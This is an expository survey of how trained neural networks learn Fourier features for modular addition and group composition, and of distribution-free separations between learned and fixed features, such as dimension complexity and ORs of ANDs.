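A network that has learned modular addition computes with waves around the ring of numbers, called the characters of the ring. Nanda and co-authors found this in 2023 by examining the internal computations of small transformers, which placed the numbers on circles and added them by combining rotations. Gromov gave explicit wave solutions for two-layer networks the same year. Fourier analysis shows how a trained network singles out the useful characters, which a kernel on one-hot inputs cannot do.

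### Adding with cosines

In a two-layer network with the activation function z² and no biases, each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each possible answer c. For a frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p, a neuron can have the input weights cos(ωa + φ) and cos(ωb + φ) and the output weights cos(ωc + 2φ).

The square contains the product 2cos(ωa + φ)cos(ωb + φ), which equals cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(ω(a − b)). Multiplying the first of these waves by the output weight gives ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), plus a wave that still depends on φ. The phase cancels in the first part because the output phase is twice the input phase, and this cosine is largest when c is the right answer. In full, the neuron adds to the score for c

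cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Three neurons with phases 0°, 120° and 240° cancel the last two terms, so their average is cos²(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b − c)). For p = 5 there are two frequencies, and six neurons cover them. On the pair (1, 2) they give these scores:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.530 | 0.030 | −0.500 |
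| 1 | −0.530 | 0.030 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.202 | −0.077 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.655 | 0.095 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.202 | −0.077 | 0.125 |

The right answer, 3, has the highest score. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived the total for any odd prime. Up to a constant factor, it is

−½ + (p/4)·[c = a + b] + (p/8)·[c = 2a] + (p/8)·[c = 2b],

where the brackets are 1 or 0 as before and the equalities hold modulo p. The false peaks at 2a and 2b explain the two scores of 0.125. They arise because both inputs use the same weights. If a and b have separate weights with independent phases, the false peaks cancel too, and the right answer leads by p/4 on every pair.

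One frequency is enough to get every answer right, but the right answer's lead over the wrong ones can be tiny. For p = 113, with all the neurons on frequency 1, the lead is about 0.00002 on the worst pair. Spreading the same number of neurons over all 56 frequencies gives a lead of 14. He et al. compared such hand-built networks for p = 23, with 128 neurons each. The cross-entropy loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. Phases matter as much. When they covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess.

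### The best neuron has one frequency

A neuron with arbitrary weights is a mixture of frequencies. Let α_k and φ_k be the size and phase of frequency k in its input weights, and β_k and ψ_k the same for its output weights. The margin that the neuron adds, meaning the score of the right answer minus the average score, sums over the whole table to

(p²/2) Σ_k α_k² β_k cos(2φ_k − ψ_k).

No term mixes two frequencies, because a wave of frequency 1 in a and a wave of frequency 2 in b do not combine into a function of a + b. Each term is largest when the output phase is twice the input phase. For weights of a fixed total size, the sum is largest when all the weights are on one frequency. Spreading them evenly over K frequencies divides the sum by √K, so with two equal frequencies the sum is 71% as large as with one.

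Morwani and co-authors turned this preference into a theorem in 2023 for two-layer networks with squared activation, no biases and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, on the full table. Among networks of a given size, those with the largest margin on their worst pair consist of single-frequency neurons, which together use every frequency. The theorem defines size as the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. A neuron's output also grows as the cube of its weights, so one neuron can be split into two smaller ones without changing the output or the size. Under the usual sum of squares, the split would increase the size by 26%, so that measure favours a few large neurons.

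The theorem describes the best network for that measure of size, not the network that gradient descent reaches. Trained networks need not use every frequency. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained one-block transformers for p = 113, and when held-out accuracy passed 50%, the representation fed to the output layer contained only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies.

### How the starting weights choose the frequency

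He et al. trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on the complete addition table modulo 23. Each neuron ended with a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase. All eleven frequencies appeared across the network, and the phases were spread evenly around the circle.

The trained network kept perfect accuracy when ReLU was replaced with the absolute value, z² or z⁴, but fell to chance with z or z³. The doubled phase explains the difference. Shifting φ by 180° flips the sign of a neuron's input z but leaves 2φ unchanged, so two neurons with opposite phases and the same output weights together contribute σ(z) + σ(−z). This sum is |z| for ReLU and zero for any odd function.

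To see how such neurons form, suppose that the weights start small. The network's outputs are then close to zero, and He and colleagues show that lowering the cross-entropy is the same as raising the average margin. For a squared neuron that margin is the sum over frequencies above, so each frequency evolves on its own. With D = 2φ − ψ as the phase mismatch, gradient descent with small steps gives

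dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D, dβ/dt = pα² cos D, dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

The mismatch D always moves towards zero. A frequency whose mismatch exceeds 90° shrinks until the mismatch falls below 90°, then grows. Because α²β sin D stays constant, α²β grows as sin D falls. If α and β start equal and D starts at 90°, reducing sin D to 0.1 takes a 2.4-fold increase in α and a 1.8-fold increase in β. The phases therefore align while the weights are still small.

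After alignment, α approaches √2·β, and β grows at the rate 2pβ². At this rate, β would diverge at time 1/(2pβ₀), where β₀ is its starting size. A rival frequency that starts 10% smaller has grown only tenfold by then. In a real network, the outputs stop being small before β diverges, but by the time they do, one frequency already dominates the neuron. He et al. call this a lottery because the frequencies' random starting sizes and mismatches determine which one wins.

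### What weight decay removes

When trained on only part of the modular addition table, the network first reaches a noisy version of the Fourier solution. He et al. trained on 75% of the pairs for p = 23, with strong weight decay. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, but at different speeds. Test accuracy reached about 70% because the network treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike and had seen the mirror images of the test pairs it got right. It failed on every test pair whose mirror image was also missing from the training set.

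In the next stage, the loss kept strengthening each neuron's dominant frequency while weight decay shrank the others, and test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000 the loss was nearly zero, and weight decay alone slowly removed what remained. These are experimental observations, whereas He and colleagues' theorems concern training on the full table.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, give weight decay an earlier role. Adding decay at rate λ to the growth equation gives dβ/dt = 2pβ² − λβ, so an aligned frequency grows only if β starts above λ/(2p). A neuron dies out if none of its frequencies starts above this threshold.

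They trained networks of 2,000 neurons for p = 113 on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Most neurons shrank to nothing, and those that grew had concentrated on one frequency. The outcome depended on λ:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits clean and random labels, 0% test accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Fits both, with test accuracy near 100% |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and forgets the random labels |
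| 0.001 | Training fails |

The two roles are compatible, because a neuron can pass the threshold and still carry weaker frequencies that decay removes later.

### An account that starts from the data

Wang and colleagues object mainly that the lottery account writes the weights as waves from the outset, and so assumes the answer. They start from the training set and tabulate, for each first number x, how often the second number is y and the answer is z. These frequencies form a p-by-p matrix for each x. For the full addition table, its entries are 1/p where z = x + y modulo p and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying a function by it shifts the function x places around the ring and scales it by 1/p.

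For small weights, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data only through these matrices, if the activation function has a second-order term at zero and each answer is equally common in every row and column. All shifts of a ring have the same eigenvectors, the characters. Writing the weights in that basis gives the same separate equations for each frequency, so the two accounts predict the same dynamics. Starting from the data also explains where the basis comes from and gives a method for other operations. For the bitwise XOR of numbers from 0 to 63, the matrices' shared eigenvectors are the characters of the six-bit cube, and the neurons that grew in Wang and colleagues' XOR networks concentrated on single products of bits.

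The truncated equations were checked against a real network trained on the full table for p = 7 from identical starting weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those neurons. Random guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right about a third of the time. The truncated gradient also had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the true gradient. The approach does not cover ReLU directly, since ReLU has no second derivative at zero.

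The data statistics also explain why networks initially fit random labels faster than correct ones. Pairs that share both a number and a label reinforce each other early in training, but in the addition table, two pairs that share a number never share an answer. When 10% of labels are random, a randomly labelled pair has the same label as about two others in its row and column on average, compared with 0.2 for a correctly labelled pair.

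### Matrices in place of characters

A character turns the group's operation into multiplication of numbers. Since numbers commute, characters miss much of the structure of a group in which the order of multiplication matters. A representation instead assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is irreducible if no single change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks.

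The group of six permutations of three objects has three irreducible representations. One sends every permutation to the number 1. Another sends a permutation to +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The third sends each permutation to a 2-by-2 matrix that rotates or reflects an equilateral triangle. The squares of the matrix sizes add up to the size of the group, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For the 120 permutations of five objects, the sizes are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The entries of these matrices, suitably scaled, form an orthonormal basis for functions on the group, so a function's Fourier coefficient for a representation of size d is a d-by-d matrix. In a commutative group every d is 1, so each coefficient is a single number.

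He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, trained two-layer networks to predict gh from g and h. With small outputs and squared activation, the average margin of one neuron is proportional to

Σ_ρ d_ρ · tr(Ŵ[ρ]* V̂[ρ] Û[ρ]),

where Û, V̂ and Ŵ are the Fourier coefficients of its weights for g, for h and for the answer, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The sum omits the representation that sends everything to 1. For a ring, it reduces to the sum over frequencies.

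He and colleagues prove that from random starting weights, with probability one, each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The surviving coefficient matrices have rank one, so each is a column vector times a row vector, and each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two (or their conjugate transposes). The proof first shows that the margin rises throughout training, so the weights approach a stationary point. It then shows that every stationary point without this structure either is reached only from a set of starting weights that has probability zero, or has a direction in which the margin rises, which training from a random start almost surely follows.

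The proof uses a first-order approximation to the cross-entropy. The paper shows that training on the true loss follows the approximate path closely only for a limited time, which is longer when the output scale is smaller. The convergence result, however, concerns unlimited training time.

In experiments, neurons learned larger representations more often, although a small representation can reach a higher margin. Random weights show the same tendency. On average, a random weight vector has a share d²/|G| of its squared length in a representation of size d, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. For the group of 24 permutations of four objects, that share is 3/8 for each representation of size three and 1/24 for each of size one. No theorem yet gives the proportions of neurons that learn each representation.

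### Proofs, special starts and experiments

The theorems and the experiments support the picture of single-frequency neurons to different degrees:

| Claim | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The largest-margin network has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency | Proved | Squared activation, full table, at least 4(p − 1) neurons |
| Each neuron converges to one irreducible representation | Proved from random starts | Squared activation, full table, weight vectors of fixed length, first-order loss |
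| Frequencies occur equally often, with phases spread evenly | Proved from random starts | The same, with shared input weights, unlimited neurons and a commutative group with an odd number of elements |
| A neuron keeps its frequency while its phases align | Proved from special starts | Each neuron starts with one frequency at a tiny size; early training only |
| The best-aligned frequency wins | Proved from special starts | All frequencies start at the same size |
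| The largest frequency wins | Proved from special starts | All phases start aligned, input and output sizes match |
| ReLU networks reach the same features from ordinary random weights | Observed | p = 23, 512 neurons |
| Networks learn non-commutative groups perfectly | Observed | A group of 21 elements |
| Weight decay removes the losing frequencies after memorisation | Observed | 75% of the table, p = 23 |

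The odd number of elements excludes the Boolean cube, where every character is its own complex conjugate.

ReLU needs its own row because the probability-one theorem fails for it. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies one ReLU neuron trained on the full table with cross-entropy and no weight decay. The starting weights make the neuron active only on the pair (0, 0), and its output weight for the right answer, 0, is lower than its output weights for the wrong answers. Being active therefore raises the loss, so gradient descent reduces the neuron's input until it reaches zero. The neuron then outputs zero for every pair and receives no gradient.

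The frozen weights take one value at 0 and another everywhere else. Such a spike contains every frequency equally, so each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has 2/(p − 1) of the energy, which is 50% for p = 5 and 1.8% for p = 113. Slightly different starting weights lead to the same kind of result, so this outcome has positive probability under Gaussian starting weights.

The paper's appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, extends the result to gradient descent with fixed steps and to smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for negative inputs. It also describes neurons that stay active on one table entry forever. These neurons grow without limit and memorise that entry, with the same even spread of frequencies.

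The counterexample works at any scale of starting weights, so small weights alone do not guarantee a single frequency. It relies on ReLU being exactly zero over a range of inputs. A squared neuron has no such range, so the squared activation in He and colleagues' group theorem is a real restriction. The question remains open for activation functions that are positive everywhere, such as softplus. Morwani and co-authors' theorem is unaffected because it concerns the largest-margin network, not the path of training.

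For large p these starts are very rare, because a random neuron is active on about half of the pairs on average. So Memana's result is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that all 512 of their ReLU neurons specialised.

### Better features at a nearly constant loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure progress towards the Fourier solution by the Fourier fraction, the share of the hidden layer's variance over the whole table that depends only on a + b. To compute it, they average each neuron's output over all pairs with the same sum. A random pattern has an expected fraction of 1/(p + 1). The largest-margin network reaches only 2/5, because squaring cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ′) produces waves in 2a, 2b, a − b and a + b. Their variances are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4 : 4, so the wave in a + b has 4/10 of the total.

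This share rose from 2% to 12% in their 20 networks for p = 31, while the training loss stayed near 1.5, compared with 3.4 for a uniform guess. The features can improve while the loss stays flat because cross-entropy measures confidence. Once a network classifies every training pair correctly, the loss can take any value below that of a uniform guess.

The training method also helps. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan rescale every update to a fixed length, so the weights keep moving however small the gradient is. When they used the ordinary gradient direction at fixed length for the hidden layers of deeper networks, the networks still generalised, but the loss fell as they did.

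They prove that the combination is possible in two cases, both from starting weights built for the purpose:

- For any prime p ≥ 101, the training set is the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, just under half the table. The loss stays within 0.0201 of the uniform guess's, with every training pair right. The Fourier fraction gains more than 0.0998, and held-out accuracy goes from 0 to 100%. For p = 101, the network needs at least 515,302 neurons.
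- For large primes and a random 80% of the table, the loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be as low as one likes. A new output layer fitted to the hidden features is accurate on held-out pairs after one update, while the network itself is accurate only at the end. The Fourier fraction rises at every update but stays of order 1/p. The width is p²(p − 1)².

The first proof shows how training loss can stay flat while held-out accuracy improves. One group of neurons classifies the training pairs by a small margin and does not change. A second group responds only to held-out pairs and gives them wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks the second group until the first group's correct answers determine the output on held-out pairs, while the scores on training pairs stay the same. Neither theorem shows that training from random weights reaches such a state.

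The experiments that start from random weights succeed only in some settings. In a separate set of two-layer networks, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan required most of the rise in held-out accuracy to occur while the loss was nearly constant and the network classified every training pair correctly. Nine of ten runs met this criterion for p = 23, four for p = 31 and none for p = 47, 61 or 101. At p = 31, networks with three to five hidden layers met it in 117 of 120 runs after the last layer's learning rate was tuned.

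In one-block transformers trained on 20% of the pairs for p = 113, the loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy climbed on held-out pairs (a, b) whose mirror images (b, a) were also missing from training. The Fourier fraction of the representation before the output layer rose by about 0.8. The loss rose only when the output scale slowly shrank during training, and it fell in every run with the scale held fixed.

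### Neurons that start out as waves

With a sine activation, a single pair of neurons can add. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* treats sums of m numbers, where the network receives a count of how often each number occurs. If S is the ordinary sum and ω = 2π/p, two neurons can compute sin(ωS) and sin(ωS + π/2) = cos(ωS). The output layer combines them into

cos(ωc)cos(ωS) + sin(ωc)sin(ωS) = cos(ω(S − c)),

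which is largest when c is the remainder of S. With biases, the same two neurons work for every m. Without biases, they work for one fixed m, because each number's weight can carry a share π/(2m) of the phase.

ReLU networks need more neurons as the input length m grows. On inputs with j ones and m − j zeros, the correct answer is j mod p, which cycles through all p values as j increases. A network of d ReLU neurons is piecewise linear in j with at most d bends, and between two bends each answer can have the highest output on only one interval. The paper proves that the width must be at least (m − p)/(p + 2), which is 143 neurons for m = 1,000 and p = 5. A ReLU network without biases also cannot be correct on all inputs of two lengths m₁ and m₂ that leave different remainders mod p. Multiplying all the counts by the same positive number does not change its prediction, so it gives the same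 answer for m₁ ones as for m₂ ones.

The paper also shows that any constant-width sine network that fits its training set has a low error rate after about p examples, up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the lower bound for learners that treat all answers alike. For width d, the bound is about d·p examples and also holds for ReLU networks.

For sums of two numbers, the theorems give sine no advantage over ReLU. Four ReLU neurons can compute a + b in ordinary arithmetic and subtract p when the sum reaches p, and a linear output layer can pick the right answer. The bound for ReLU networks of that width is also about p examples. This bound assumes that training finds a small network that fits the data, which gradient descent may not do.

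In the paper's experiments, trained sine networks generalised better than ReLU networks of the same design. They also kept near-perfect accuracy on sums far longer than those in training, where the ReLU networks fell to chance. This advantage depends on training the hidden weights. With one-hot inputs and independent random weights, relabelling the numbers doesn't change a sine network's kernel at initialisation, so the lower bound for kernels applies to it too.

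## Rules made of ORs and ANDs: an advantage under every input distribution

Every advantage of trained networks described so far depends on how the inputs are distributed. The theorems on parities and staircases mostly assume uniformly distributed strings, and those on modular addition weight all pairs equally. The counting bound for kernels also needs a uniform distribution, because characters are orthogonal only when all inputs are equally likely. For example, if the first two bits of every string agree, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are the same function.

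The input distribution affects the network just as much, since a network learns a parity far more easily from biased bits than from uniform ones. In distribution-free learning, one network and one training procedure must reach a small error on every target in a class, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The first proof that learned features can still beat fixed ones under this requirement appeared in 2026.

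### Dimension complexity

Dimension complexity, which Ben-David and co-authors defined in 2002, measures the power of fixed features without reference to a distribution. Take a class of functions with values +1 and −1. Its dimension complexity is the smallest number p for which some map φ to p features gives every function h in the class the form

h(x) = sign(⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩) for every input x.

The weights w_h may depend on the function, but the features may not. Only the sign of the prediction matters, whereas the earlier bounds mostly concerned squared error.

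The ANDs on d bits have a small dimension complexity. With bits written as 0 and 1, x₁ AND NOT x₂ is true exactly when x₁ − x₂ − ½ is positive. Every other AND of bits and negated bits is also true exactly when some linear function of the bits is positive, so the d bits and a constant are enough features. For 20 bits, 21 features represent all 3.5 billion ANDs.

Parities are at the other extreme. If a class is written as a table of plus and minus ones, with a row for each function and a column for each input, its dimension complexity is the table's sign rank, the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs. Forster proved in 2002 that an N-by-M table A of this kind has sign rank at least √(NM)/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The 2^d parities on d bits give orthogonal rows of length 2^(d/2), so ‖A‖ = 2^(d/2). *Sharp Logarithmic-Product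 Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* (2026) shows that the sign rank is therefore at least 2^(d/2), which is more than a million for 40 bits. This bound depends only on the table, so it holds for every input distribution.

### Why parities do not settle the matter

Gaussian elimination learns parities under every distribution, but theorists believe that ordinary gradient training cannot do so when the parities have many bits. Parities therefore show that some learning algorithms have an advantage over fixed features, but not that ordinary networks do. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, notes that specially built networks can learn parities by simulating Gaussian elimination.

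Parities of k bits, with k small, do not give this advantage either. Using one feature for each parity gives a dimension complexity of at most C(d, k), and methods that learn from noisy averages need on the order of C(d, k) queries.

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether a linear model can learn everything that gradient descent on a reasonable network learns under every distribution. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, give a formal version of the question. Suppose a fully connected ReLU network with S weights learns a class to error below ¼ in T steps of SGD, under every distribution. Is the class's dimension complexity then at most a constant times TS, roughly the training time?

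### An answer for statistical queries

Feldman and colleagues also asked the question about statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q to within a tolerance τ, without seeing any individual examples. For example, a query can measure how often bit 7 is 0 and the label is +1. An average over about 1/τ² examples can answer a query, so the resources the algorithm needs depend on both the number of queries and the tolerance. Each entry of a gradient is also an average over examples, so theorists use these algorithms as a stand-in for gradient training.

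Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, answered no to this version of the question. Each input is a string of m³ bits, divided into m blocks of m² bits. Each rule is an OR of m ANDs, one per block, and each AND may use any bits of its block or their negations. For example, when m = 2, one rule is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₅ AND x₇ AND NOT x₈).

For each string y, the class contains the rule that is true of x when some block has no position where x and y are both 1. The lower bound comes from an older theorem of Razborov and Sherstov, which shows that the table of these rules has sign rank at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. The whole class therefore needs at least that many fixed features.

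Patel's algorithm starts with predictors that are only slightly better than guessing. If the two labels are about equally common, one of the m ANDs must be true on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. That AND is never true when the label is −1, so it predicts the label with accuracy at least ½ + 1/(5m). No single AND fits all the labels, but an algorithm that Diakonikolas and co-authors found in 2025 still does nearly as well as the best AND. A block has N = m² bits, and the algorithm's complexity on N bits is about 2^(N^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

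Patel runs this algorithm on every block and keeps the best predictor. Boosting then repeats the procedure with more weight on the inputs that earlier predictors got wrong, and combines the predictors. This works because the algorithm for ANDs succeeds under every distribution, including the reweighted ones. The total running time is about 2^(m^(2/3)), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

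### Neurons that count violated conditions

In October 2026, Barzilai proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class at a similar cost. The hidden neurons form m groups, and each group reads one block. A neuron receives every bit of its block together with the bit's negation, so exactly m² of its 2m² inputs are 1. Training has two stages:

1. The hidden layer takes one gradient step on a batch of examples. Each weight moves by exactly 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or stays put if its gradient is zero. While computing this gradient, the algorithm adds fresh random noise to each neuron's bias for each example.
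2. The hidden layer stays fixed, and SGD fits the output weights on new examples. This is a convex problem, as in a random-feature model.

The noise makes each neuron active on a random part of the batch. If a neuron has a positive output weight and happens to be active on just a few examples, all labelled +1, a larger output on them lowers the loss. The step therefore adds 1 to the weight of every input that equals 1 in at least one of those examples.

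If a neuron is active only on an example with 1010 in a block of four bits, the step raises its weights on x₁, NOT x₂, x₃ and NOT x₄. On a new string, the weighted sum is then 4 minus the number of bits that differ from 1010, ignoring the tiny starting weights. If the neuron is also active on an example with 1001, the step raises the weights on NOT x₃ and x₄ too. Since x₃, x₄ and their negations always contribute 2 in total, the sum becomes 4 minus the number of differences in the first two bits. If the AND for this block is x₁ AND NOT x₂, each of those differences is a violated condition.

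In general, such a neuron counts the changes in the bits on which all its examples agree. Examples that satisfy the AND agree on every bit the AND uses, so the count includes every violated condition, but it may also include changes in irrelevant bits. Suppose many strings satisfying the AND still have a count above some cutoff r. Adding one of them to the neuron's examples removes more than r irrelevant bits from the count. This can happen at most about m²/r times, so a group of order m²/r examples is enough to make such strings rare. The noise is very unlikely to pick out exactly the right group for any given neuron, so the network needs enough neurons for this to happen in some of them.

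Among strings with a count of at most r, the AND is true when there are no violations and false when there are between 1 and r. A polynomial of degree about √r, up to a logarithmic factor, can equal 1 at zero violations and stay close to 0 from 1 to r. The network builds this polynomial from the neurons' small random starting weights, much as a random-feature model would. Neurons with the same count but evenly spaced biases combine into a feature that vanishes when the count exceeds r, so this cutoff comes from the training examples.

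The logarithm of the required width has a part of order m²/r, from finding the right groups, and a part of order √r, from the polynomial. Choosing r = m^(4/3) makes both m^(2/3). To reach an expected error of ε under any distribution, the network then needs a training time of at most

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

### The size of the gap

Ignoring logarithmic factors, a training time of R is enough to learn a rule with m = (log R)^(3/2) blocks, while a fixed-feature method needs at least R to a power of order √(log R) features. Barzilai states a slightly weaker power, of order (log R)^(1/3), which absorbs the logarithmic factors. This power still grows with R, so no polynomial in the training time bounds the dimension complexity, but the bound is far smaller than an exponential one. For R = 10¹², with all constants set to one, Barzilai's bound gives about 10³⁶ features, while 2^R has 300 billion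 digits.

The theorem shows no gap at practical sizes. With the unknown constants set to one and ε = 0.1, the bound on the network's training time falls below 2^m only when m exceeds about 330 million, which means strings of more than 10²⁵ bits. The training time is not polynomial in the length of the string. Patel gets polynomial training time by letting the rule depend on only about (log n)^(9/2) of the n bits.

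A halfspace in d dimensions is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. Bun and Juvekar (2026), in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, proved that intersections of two halfspaces need exponentially many fixed features, although Alman, Patel and Servedio had found a faster way to learn them. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents:

| Class | Fixed features needed | Learner for every distribution | Learner's cost |
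|---|---|---|---|
| Parities of d bits | 2^(d/2) | Gaussian elimination | polynomial in d |
| Intersections of two halfspaces | 2^d | Alman and co-authors' algorithm | 2^√d |
| ORs of m ANDs | 2^m | Statistical-query algorithm | 2^(m^(2/3)) |
| ORs of m ANDs | 2^m | Two-layer ReLU network | 2^(m^(2/3)) |

### Exact and approximate features

Dimension complexity requires the features to represent every rule without error, while the network may err on a fraction ε of inputs. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) notes that exact representation can be an unnecessarily strict requirement for learning. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) gives a class on n bits that needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) features for exact representation, for some constant c > 0, but only order n⁴/ε random features if an error of ε is allowed. Bun and Juvekar give a family in which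 allowing an error of ⅓ reduces the number of features from exponential in d to 2d + 1.

For most rules in Patel's class, random features may do about as well as the network. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) proves a result about any class that a model can learn under every input distribution by mini-batch SGD with rounded gradients. If a target is drawn at random from such a class, by any probability distribution, a random-feature model can approximate it with high probability. The number of features needed is polynomial in the number of weights, the number of steps and the precision of the rounding. The theorem fails without a limit on precision, because SGD with fine enough gradients can learn parities.

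Their proof uses statistical queries, so it also applies to Patel's algorithm. It implies that about 2^(m^(2/3)) random features, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, approximate most of the rules in his class. Barzilai's gap is therefore between the network and features that represent every rule exactly.

An older result does rule out approximation by random features, but only for one input distribution. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) studied a single ReLU neuron max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b) as the target, with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and a weight vector of length d². They proved that if a combination of r random features has a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then r times the largest output weight must be exponential in d. The features can be almost any functions, including the outputs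 of deep random networks, as long as their size is not itself exponential in d. Gradient methods, by contrast, can learn a single neuron on Gaussian inputs.

This bound does not apply to classification. A neuron's output exceeds a threshold t ≥ 0 exactly when ⟨w, x⟩ + b − t is positive, so the d coordinates and a constant are enough features to represent every such rule under every distribution. Yehudai and Shamir's problem is hard because it requires matching the neuron's values.

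### How natural the training is

Feldman and colleagues asked about reasonable networks because a contrived one can simulate almost any algorithm. Barzilai calls the two-stage method natural, and notes that theoretical work on feature learning often uses a single hidden-layer step or added noise. But the formal question was about a fully connected network trained with SGD, and this construction departs from both.

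The network's wiring follows the blocks of the rule, but a network in practice would not come with the right blocks. The comparison with fixed features is still fair, because dimension complexity allows features designed with full knowledge of the class. The noise is a larger departure from practice. To select an example, the noise on it has to exceed about m², the number of bits in a block, while the noise on the rest of the batch stays below that level. The sign step also matters, because the counting argument needs equal steps and the sign step moves a weight by a full unit however small its gradient is. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a comparable gap.

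The answer to the original question is yes, under two assumptions, for a simpler network: a two-layer ReLU network without biases, trained by ordinary SGD on n bits written as ±1. The proof, produced by Zhang and colleagues' VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, assumes that every target changes sign when all the bits flip and that the expected error is below 1/(2(n + 1)). For such a network, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x, as in the first section, so the n bits themselves are enough features for any class that the network learns this accurately under every distribution.
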